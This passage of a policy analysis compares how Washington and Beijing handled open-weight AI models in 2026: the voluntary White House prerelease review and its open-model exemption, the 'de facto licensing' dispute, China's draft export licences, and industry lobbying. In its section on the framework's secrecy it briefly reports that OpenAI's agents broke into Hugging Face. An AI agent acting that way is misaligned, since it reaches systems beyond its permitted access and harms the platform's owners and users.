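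Almost everything else comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The most detailed account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its sources said that the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, without clearly defining the last two terms. They also said that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited access for employees and detailed logs of who used it. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that open models were exempt. The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but so many sources agree that the exemption is fairly certain, though its wording is not.

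The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal, that officials told companies at the briefing they were considering adding open-weight models to the review later.

Reports also differ on whose open models are exempt. In the Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies", and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, used almost the same words. According to The Standard, Bloomberg reported that officials had told companies the review would not apply to Chinese open models either. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ramkumar also wrote that the review covered only closed American models, which would leave out Chinese open models even without an explicit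 exemption.

The difference matters little while the review is voluntary, because Moonshot and Alibaba have no reason to submit their models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The difference would matter a lot if Congress or the administration made the review compulsory.

Another uncertainty is how the framework treats models released in stages, which nobody has reported. If an American company first offered a model on its own servers, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, the model would be closed at first and open some weeks later. The clause that Axios described protects open models once they are out, so it would not help at the first stage. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that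 they did not know whether they could submit their models.

### The dispute over a de facto licence

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is "voluntary" in name only. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but bases his case on the sequence in which the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI then agreed to a limited release, and officials later decided when the wider release could go ahead. He sees the export order as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. Conner also fears favouritism, since an administration that chooses trusted partners in secret could give one political party early access and refuse it to the other.

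Some people on the right agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who in 2023 had called the senators' letter to Meta a threat, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than Biden's order. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

The administration's defenders cite the order's text. In *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, wrote that the order identifies dangerous capabilities without turning Washington into "the national software-release office". The order expressly rejects licensing, and a developer that declines the review breaks none of its rules.

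Conner calls the Anthropic letter a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is a fair political criticism, but the two can be legally consistent, because the order denied only that its own section authorised a licence, and Commerce claimed its authority from export law. Legion LegalTech asked the court to decide the separate question of whether export law allowed the letter.

Applying the three tests to each measure separately gives different results.

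| Measure | Binding | Permission before release | Covers publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | No | No | No, by all accounts |
| Letter to Anthropic | Yes | For foreign users, but only after the models were out | No, it named two closed models |
| Request to OpenAI | No | In practice, for 13 days | No |

The letter to Anthropic came closest to a licence for a closed model, because it was binding and required permission. But it arrived after the release, so it worked more like a recall. The request to OpenAI came before the wide release, but no one has identified any legal force behind it. Conner's phrase reasonably describes how these two companies had to behave in June and July 2026.

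The evidence that the arrangement was a lasting system is weaker. It consists mainly of one company that the government compelled and another that, two weeks later, did what officials asked. Google also gave officials early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but it may have feared an export order or only wanted good relations. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on audits and internal controls, which Trump called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets the accord as a move away from government scrutiny.

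None of the three measures licensed open weights, and Conner does not claim they did. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with public disclosure and review by the courts, and he would apply those safeguards to any restriction on open-weight models too.

### Why the review left out open models

Commerce could rely on a letter because Anthropic could switch its models off. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, a letter a few days later would have come too late. To control an open model in the same way, Commerce would have had to act before publication, but the administration had just said it was not creating a permission requirement.

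The voluntary review depends on the same kind of control. A closed developer has to stay on good terms with the government because officials can interrupt its sales at any time. They have much less to interrupt when a developer publishes its weights. American open developers still have government contracts and other business to protect, but some Chinese ones may have nothing that US officials can threaten. Government control therefore grew most over closed models, which are the easiest to withdraw, and hardly at all over models whose published weights nobody can recall.

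The review could still help officials anticipate what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA's 2024 plan depended on officials spotting a dangerous ability in closed models, and acting on it, before open models caught up. Early access to the best closed models should help them spot it sooner. By the British estimate, open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so officials might have some warning. But the order did not help them act faster, because it created no power to stop a model's publication.

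Oktenli defends the exemption by arguing that testing is less meaningful for an open model. Once the weights are public, people fine-tune them, attach tools and create thousands of variants, so a federal test could be out of date within days and still give users a false sense of government approval. He would instead test the systems people run, with their tools and network access, and concentrate on those that can act on their own. He also argues that compulsory tests would favour large companies, and that China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release.

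His first argument is weaker than it looks, because testers can fine-tune a model themselves before release to see how dangerous others could make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would not foresee every variant, but they might find the obvious dangers while the developer could still withhold the weights. Testing deployed systems would work for hospitals and banks, which have reason to cooperate, but not for attackers, who will not submit their systems for inspection.

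Oktenli's arguments about cost and China are better, but they apply mostly to compulsory testing. Adding open models to a voluntary review would have obliged no one to take part. Even so, Oktenli wants open developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, and the government to say which kinds of capability concern it. Tech Brew suggests that the administration's main reason for the exemption was probably to encourage American companies to build more open models, which fits the AI Action Plan and the position Nvidia and other companies had taken in their July letter.

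Critics of the exemption point out that the review does not cover the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the policy could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. It is unclear how customers will respond. A company may prefer a model that Washington cannot turn off, especially after the Fable shutdown. But some open developers told Nolan they feared customers would choose closed models because the government had approved them.

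Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, criticised the framework's secrecy but not the exemption. Its president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies to banks, whose auditors and customers need to know what counts as a violation (Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). ARI issued its statement soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mitchell, officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document changes. Those reasons do not explain why the definition of a covered model should be secret, though they could justify classifying the tests, since publishing them might show developers how to pass them or attackers what to look for.

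By September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, and no later publication is known. Open-source developers largely missed the August preview, so most of them know about their exemption only from the press, and officials could narrow it without telling them.

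## China's draft export licences for large models

Most of the capable open models that the American review left out came from Chinese companies, over which Beijing had far more power than Washington did. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring developers to get an export licence before sending the weights of the largest models abroad. They also promised to make licences for open-source releases nearly automatic.

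### The rules of 2023

China already had something like a licence for chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, lists "a licencing regime" among the burdens the country's AI industry already faced.

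The Measures probably do not cover publishing weights alone, because they regulate services and exempt companies and research bodies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Someone who downloads a model and uses it to run a public chatbot in Shanghai becomes the provider and has to register. A regulator might argue that a download page open to everyone is also a service, but none is known to have done so.

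The regulator could influence developers without a clear rule, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also run chatbots in China that need its approval. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This inference is fairly safe for K3, because officials were already discussing limits on advanced models with developers when it came out.

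### The summer of 2026

By Webster's account, open releases had put Chinese technology into use around the world, earned goodwill, and helped start-ups find investors and staff. They also suited companies that had too few chips to serve every user themselves. He doubts that officials would end them for fear of dissidents, because the state already watches the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. He thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

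In May a roundtable of Chinese legal experts proposed dividing open-source AI into tiers, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced technologies would need a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. The experts could not make rules, but an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their discussion. Their scheme would have been a licensing regime for open weights if failing the review had blocked publication.

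Over the following weeks the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Two said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models, but might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making the theft of AI technology a national security offence. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese systems.

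That concern could lead China to keep its best models from rivals, or to decide that a Chinese equivalent of Mythos was too dangerous for anyone to download. Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy, expected the second. He told Shen (2026), a reporter for the South China Morning Post, that China might judge such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form", as the United States had.

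At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi then turned to security and controllability, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry had tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the standards body had begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

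### What Announcement 48 would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American business. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, says that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, in which China dominates world production.

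In Announcement 48 of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export controls, 23 of them in AI. The consultation notice invited comments until 15 November on the technologies, the thresholds and the planned exceptions. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibited AI technologies and 17 restricted ones. Exporters can apply for licences only for restricted technologies.

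The prohibited group includes large models that a company trains on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and uses to provide services. It also includes AI agents built mainly for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure, and technology for generating malicious code and altering it to escape detection. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists certain systems for verifying synthetic media as prohibited.

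The restricted group includes models trained on "important data", a broader class that the internet regulator defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, this entry does not cover a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and three other conditions are met. The data must not have substantially improved core research abilities in its field, the developer must have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers. Important data that the public can lawfully obtain does not count.

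The restricted entry most relevant to open weights is a separate one covering the core technology of large models above certain thresholds. This includes their weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, training methods, and methods for running them faster. Other restricted entries cover agents, chip designs, large computing clusters, and tools that find software flaws.

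### Three thresholds, any one of which is enough

Let C be the number of operations used in training, N the number of parameters, and R the model's best place in the relevant rankings at the time of export. The law firms and ChinaTalk agree that the large-model entry applies if

C ≥ 10²⁶, or N ≥ 2 × 10¹², or R ≤ 10.

Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times instead treats important data and two trillion parameters as joint conditions, which is probably a mistake made in shortening the text. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat data and size as separate entries, and warn that a model exempt under the 0.1% rule can still fall under the large-model entry. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, also presents size and world-leading ability as alternatives.

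The compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is the same as in Biden's order and California's SB 53. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had passed it by October 2026 and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, and many of them build models that use only a small part of the network for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. If only the active parameters are counted, the rule of thumb used earlier implies that Alibaba would have to train such a model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

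The size threshold of two trillion parameters counts all parameters, active or not, so it covers models that the compute threshold misses. Four Chinese models had passed the size threshold by October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the threshold. Developers choose a model's size, so they could deliberately stay just below two trillion.

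The vaguest threshold is the ranking one, which covers models in the global top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The ministries named no particular ranking, and the evaluations can measure overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency, volume of use or other things. A cheap, popular model could qualify through heavy use even if many others were more capable. A new model would have no ranking, but Chinese developers often offer a model online before they publish its weights, which gives it time to acquire one.

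None of the three thresholds measures how much harm a model could do. ChinaTalk says the large-model entry mainly protects intellectual property, while the entries on malicious code and software flaws mainly concern security. The ministry could let a company publish its weights and still protect the training code and methods behind them.

### Registration now, licences later

The ministries only proposed the restrictions, but they imposed a registration requirement from the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision with such a requirement, and thinks Beijing wants better information before deciding what to license.

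A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses its use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can require registration in other situations. Companies decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology, and must register exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes registration as "a filing made before export, not an approval".

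In answers to reporters published with the announcement, the Ministry of Commerce explained how the licences would work once the catalogue was final. Treatment depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the answers, a large model that exceeds a threshold and has no prohibited features would be treated as follows.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
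|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence for the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence, but "lightweight" has no definition |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, automatic where the risks are controllable |
| Delivers the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
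| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, with automatic approval promised |
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |

The ministries would exempt technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so they would need no licence. But as National Law Review points out, "A first release is not 'already public'", so the developer of an unreleased model would have to apply for a licence. This gives companies a reason to publish large models before the catalogue is final.

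The ministry promised "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures" for first releases, so that developers could "basically" export as soon as they file. It has not published the procedure. The ordinary process for restricted technology suits a sale better than a public release. The exporter obtains a letter of intent before serious negotiations or signing, and then a licence for the contract. Someone who posts weights on Hugging Face has no contract with the people who will download them. The ministry seems aware of this, because its registration form has a space for exports without a contract.

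### A successor to Kimi K3

Suppose Moonshot finishes a successor to Kimi K3, also with 2.8 trillion parameters, and wants to post the weights on Hugging Face for anyone in the world to download.

Moonshot would first have to check its training data. If the company had used core data, the draft would prohibit the export, and no simplified procedure could allow it. If it had used important data, the model would fall under a restricted entry unless an exclusion applied. A developer that collects trillions of words from the internet may find it hard to show that none belong to a sensitive class, although the exclusion for publicly available important data should help.

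The next problem would be the model's hacking ability, because the draft prohibits exporting AI technology for generating malicious code that meets set thresholds and could attack critical systems. This seems aimed at specialised tools, but a general model might have the same ability. If the prohibition covered general models with this ability, Moonshot could not publish its new model, however quickly the ministry approved others. If it did not, the model might qualify for the automatic route even though it could build exploits for anyone who downloaded it. The ministry's answers leave unclear whether general models are covered, and the draft's value as a safety measure depends most on that question.

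Even if neither problem arose, the model would be restricted because of its size, regardless of its compute or ranking. Moonshot could still immediately offer it to foreigners through its own website, since that does not transfer the weights.

To publish the weights before the catalogue became final, Moonshot would only have to register, which does not require approval. The ministry's list of triggers for registration does not mention posting a file, but an open licence permits people abroad to use the technology, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register.

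After the catalogue took effect, Moonshot would need a licence before posting model weights abroad. The ministry has not said how long an automatic licence takes, what the company must submit, or when officials may take a model out of the automatic route and examine it. It is also unclear whether posting the weights on a Chinese website that foreigners could reach would count as an export. If it did not, the weights would be in the public domain, and Moonshot could repost them abroad without a licence.

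Once the weights were public, users could copy them freely under the exclusion. If Moonshot trained the model further, the new version would probably count as a new technology and need its own licence.

### After the comments closed

As of early December 2026, the ministries were not known to have adopted the revised catalogue, so the registration duty was still in force and the licence requirement had not taken effect. The delay does not suggest that they had dropped the plan, since they took almost a year to adopt the revision they proposed in December 2022 and about six months to adopt the one they proposed in January 2025.

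The only known test of the new arrangements came in the first week. The technology site IT之家 reports in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* that on 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The account added that the revision was not meant simply to restrict exports. MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17% the next day and Zhipu's by more than 8%, according to *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網.

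This shows that the two companies treated an open release as something to register, and that registration did not take long. It is weaker evidence about licences, because the source is state media, the ministry makes no decision when a company registers, and neither company had a model above two trillion parameters.

### What foreign users could lose

The draft does not require anyone to delete a Chinese model they have already downloaded, but Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, finds uncertainty about future releases. He cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who warned that the compliance work could delay or prevent Chinese companies' partnerships with global cloud providers. Z.AI, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud. A developer would normally need a licence to give a cloud provider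 unpublished weights, but the provider could download published weights like anyone else, subject to the developer's terms of use.

Some governments also rely on Chinese models. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped fund, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's national Sea-Lion model is built on Qwen. If Chinese releases stopped, both countries could keep their current models but would have to base the next ones on older weights or find another supplier.

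The Ministry of Commerce promised more help for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Beijing cannot favour these countries through open releases, because everyone else can download the same files. If it wanted to reward its partners with better models, it would have to keep some weights private and supply them under contract.

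### A licence, or a form to fill in

The registration duty is binding and, in practice, covers publishing weights, but it does not require permission. The draft's large-model entry would pass all three tests on paper if the ministries adopted it unchanged. It would be binding, it explicitly covers weights, and a developer would need a licence before the first worldwide release of a covered model. Because it would be an export rule, a release confined to China would not need a licence, but a developer has no practical way to confine a public download to one country.

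Whether the draft would pass the second test in substance depends on what "automatic" means. The developer is in effect only giving notice if officials must issue the licence once they receive a complete form, but needs permission if they can refuse or move the model to the ordinary procedure. The ministry's word "basically" allows for exceptions, which the final rules would have to specify.

Those who expect little to change can point to the ministry's own account, reported in state media outlet Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, that exports for open-source development could "proceed upon registration". Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* said companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. Beijing also has a strong reason to let open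 releases continue, because they have won Chinese companies users they could not have reached with their limited supply of chips.

The pessimists point to the industry's move towards larger models. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with between five and ten trillion parameters, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, expects the restrictions on such models to hamper development. The pessimists argue that the size threshold covers few models today but would soon cover nearly every leading one, so the largest open releases would depend on officials' continued permission. Colville said it was unclear what the promise of immediate clearance would mean in practice.

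Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes a position between these two, arguing that Beijing is not stopping the outflow now but is showing that it can. This is the most convincing reading. Approval will probably be near-automatic in the first months, given the ministry's promises and how the first registrations went. But a government that already requires a licence can start refusing one without passing a new law. The time officials need to obtain and use a power to restrict a model, called A in the discussion of NTIA's monitoring plan, could therefore fall from years to weeks in China, because officials would only have to stop approving applications automatically. American officials would still have to find that power first.

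## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the eight cases, only the US Senate proposals, India's advisory and China's draft would have made a release depend on official permission.

| Case | Proposal | Permission required? | Covered published weights? | Stage reached | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, 2023–24 | Licensing body, later a review office | Yes in both frameworks, unclear in Romney's bill | Yes in Romney's texts, not stated in Blumenthal–Hawley | One bill, no vote | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, open-source groups | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
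| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models | No | Yes | Law in force | France, Germany, Italy, Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| India, March 2024 | Government consent for unreliable models | Yes | Unclear | Ministry letter, probably not binding | Start-ups and investors | Ministry withdrew it after two weeks |
| California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, no unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | Passed both houses | Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, some Democrats | Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53 |
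| Biden's order, 2023–25 | Reports on large models, study of open weights | No | Yes, for reports | In force | Republicans | Trump revoked it |
| Measures against Chinese models, 2025–26 | Limits on federal use, disclosure by companies | No | No, only use | Mostly proposals | Start-ups, Nvidia and its co-signatories | Some federal limits |
| US prerelease review, 2026 | Voluntary testing | No | No, by press accounts | Framework finished in August | Critics of "de facto" licensing | Open models exempt |
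| China's draft, 2026 | Export licences for the largest models | Yes, with automatic approval promised | Yes | Consultation closed | None prominent in public | Pending, with registration in force |

The Chinese row could change, because Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal on 3 December 2026.

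No measure in the table required permission, covered published weights and had legal force. The binding measures required developers to provide information or do safety work, but let them decide whether to release a model. The measures that required permission never became law, and India's was the only one of these that anyone had to respond to.

### Four more countries

Britain and Canada, which are outside these four jurisdictions, provide some support for the claim that no such law exists anywhere. The British government promised in 2024 to introduce legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but it is not known to have done so. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent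 harm. The bill did not require companies to get approval before offering a system, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and puts safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on cooperation and contains no fines. Neither law makes developers wait for permission. These four countries add support for the general claim that no government enacted a licensing regime, but many others have not been checked, so "no known law" is still the right wording.

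### Organised opposition

Eight cases with nearly the same result are a poor basis for finding causes. Companies lobby against most laws that would cost them money, including many that pass, so lobbying in a case where licensing failed is weak evidence that it caused the failure. The comparison is more useful for weakening an explanation, because it can reveal a case where licensing failed without the supposed cause or advanced despite it.

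The explanation that companies and investors opposed licensing fits India best. No other government among these cases withdrew a demand for permission so soon after people objected to it.

The US Senate fits this pattern worst, because no licensing proposal came to a vote there for opponents to defeat, and some of the companies most concerned had barely begun to lobby. In the third quarter of 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework, Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on federal lobbying, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Andreessen Horowitz registered to lobby for the first time and spent $120,000. Meta spent $5.1 million on lobbying across all issues, not just AI.

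AI companies spent more on lobbying later in the period. More than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in the same period of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million. The issues they lobbied on included federal rules for releasing models and whether developers make their parameters public, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

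OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set a quarterly record for lobbying spending between July and September 2026. Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in how the companies account for lobbying. By the watchdog's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

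The industry also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its donations to a nonprofit linked to the network could not go towards elections, so not all of the $80 million was available for campaigns (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

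Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that found only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals may be higher because they include costs that the tracker could not assign to a race.

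None of these figures shows influence. A declared lobbying expense does not mean that a proposal passed or that the company got what it wanted, and a topic listed in a filing does not show which side the company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. In the elections, the network that wanted more regulation spent more, so one campaigner was wrong to tell Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The claim is also doubtful for lobbying, since Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for compulsory tests, outspent OpenAI.

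Election results are also weak evidence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Of the 48 candidates it backed, 41 won (85%), compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The most expensive contest was the June primary in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written his state's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores lost, but the claim that money beats regulation does not easily explain the result, because his opponents spent less than his supporters and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack may have helped Bores at first, since Weigel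 (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that he was not close to being the front-runner when it began.

These committees were also fighting over state regulation, and a licence for open weights was hardly an issue in the campaign. Leading the Future wanted federal rules in place of state ones, and Meta's own committee was set up partly to counter state regulation, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. By then the industry had tried and failed to get Congress to forbid state AI laws, as Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports.

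Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the Senate bill had lapsed, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had revoked Biden's order, so its spending could not have caused any of those outcomes. It might have affected later outcomes without changing any election, if legislators avoided the subject for fear of being targeted as Bores was. Spending records cannot confirm or rule out this effect.

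The industry was also not united against compulsory checks. On the day Trump signed his order in June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory prerelease testing of the most powerful models by the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder suspected a commercial motive alongside the safety concerns, because such tests would favour rich companies and might shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Congress is not known to have passed the requirement despite OpenAI's support, so opposition from leading closed developers cannot fully explain the absence of a licensing regime.

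### Weak evidence of marginal risk

Biden's order is the best case for this explanation, because NTIA gave thin evidence as its reason for advising against restrictions.

Of these cases, the prerelease review is the hardest to explain by thin evidence. If thin evidence had been the main obstacle, officials should have become more willing to restrict open models as the evidence improved. By the summer of 2026 British testers had found open models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, yet the review exempted open models in August. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*), but no change to the exemption is known.

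By press accounts, the framework covered only closed models, so an open model would be exempt however dangerous it was. A review based on marginal risk would instead measure each model and exempt those that added little risk. This difference remains even if the added risk was still unproven, as a defender of the explanation could argue. CrowdStrike's finding does not show that the attacks would have failed with another model, and a government worried about hacking has reason to test the strongest models first, which were closed.

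India also fits the pattern poorly. Its ministry introduced a permission requirement without comparing open models with closed ones, and withdrew it for reasons unrelated to any such comparison.

### National competition

Fear of losing to China explains American policy in 2025 and 2026 better than any other factor in the table. Requiring licences for American weights would have worked against the administration's aim of spreading American open models.

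The argument was much weaker in 2023, so it cannot explain why the first Senate proposals stalled.

China's draft fits the competition explanation worst. Beijing proposed licences even though its companies' open releases were succeeding, and a government that only wanted to win the competition might have left them alone. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the export catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage because other countries depend on China to supply them. A government that thinks this way may want to control a technology more tightly as its companies get better at it.

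Competition can lead a government either to promote the spread of its country's models or to restrict access to them, so competition alone does not predict policy. The US government wanted American models to spread so that foreigners would depend on them, while the Chinese government wanted the option of withholding Chinese models from people who already depended on them.

### Legal authority and legislative votes

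Saying that a bill "lacked the votes" barely explains why it failed, because it restates the failure. A missing legal power is a more useful explanation, since an official can want to require a licence, face no serious opposition and still be unable to do so.

The American review of 2026 fits this best. An early draft of Trump's order would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, but the signed text ruled that out. Even a president who wanted a compulsory scheme would probably have needed Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that under the major questions doctrine, courts expect agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. No existing statute clearly gives an agency the power to approve AI models.

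The First Amendment may also limit licensing in the United States. Mark and Scher think that it probably does not protect weights and that courts would allow a properly designed approval scheme. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build speech protections into any licence.

It is not known whether legal advice caused the change to Trump's order. Officials had also shortened the review period to placate the industry, and they may have dropped the mandatory version for the same reason. Ten days later, the administration showed some willingness to stretch the law when it used export rules against Anthropic.

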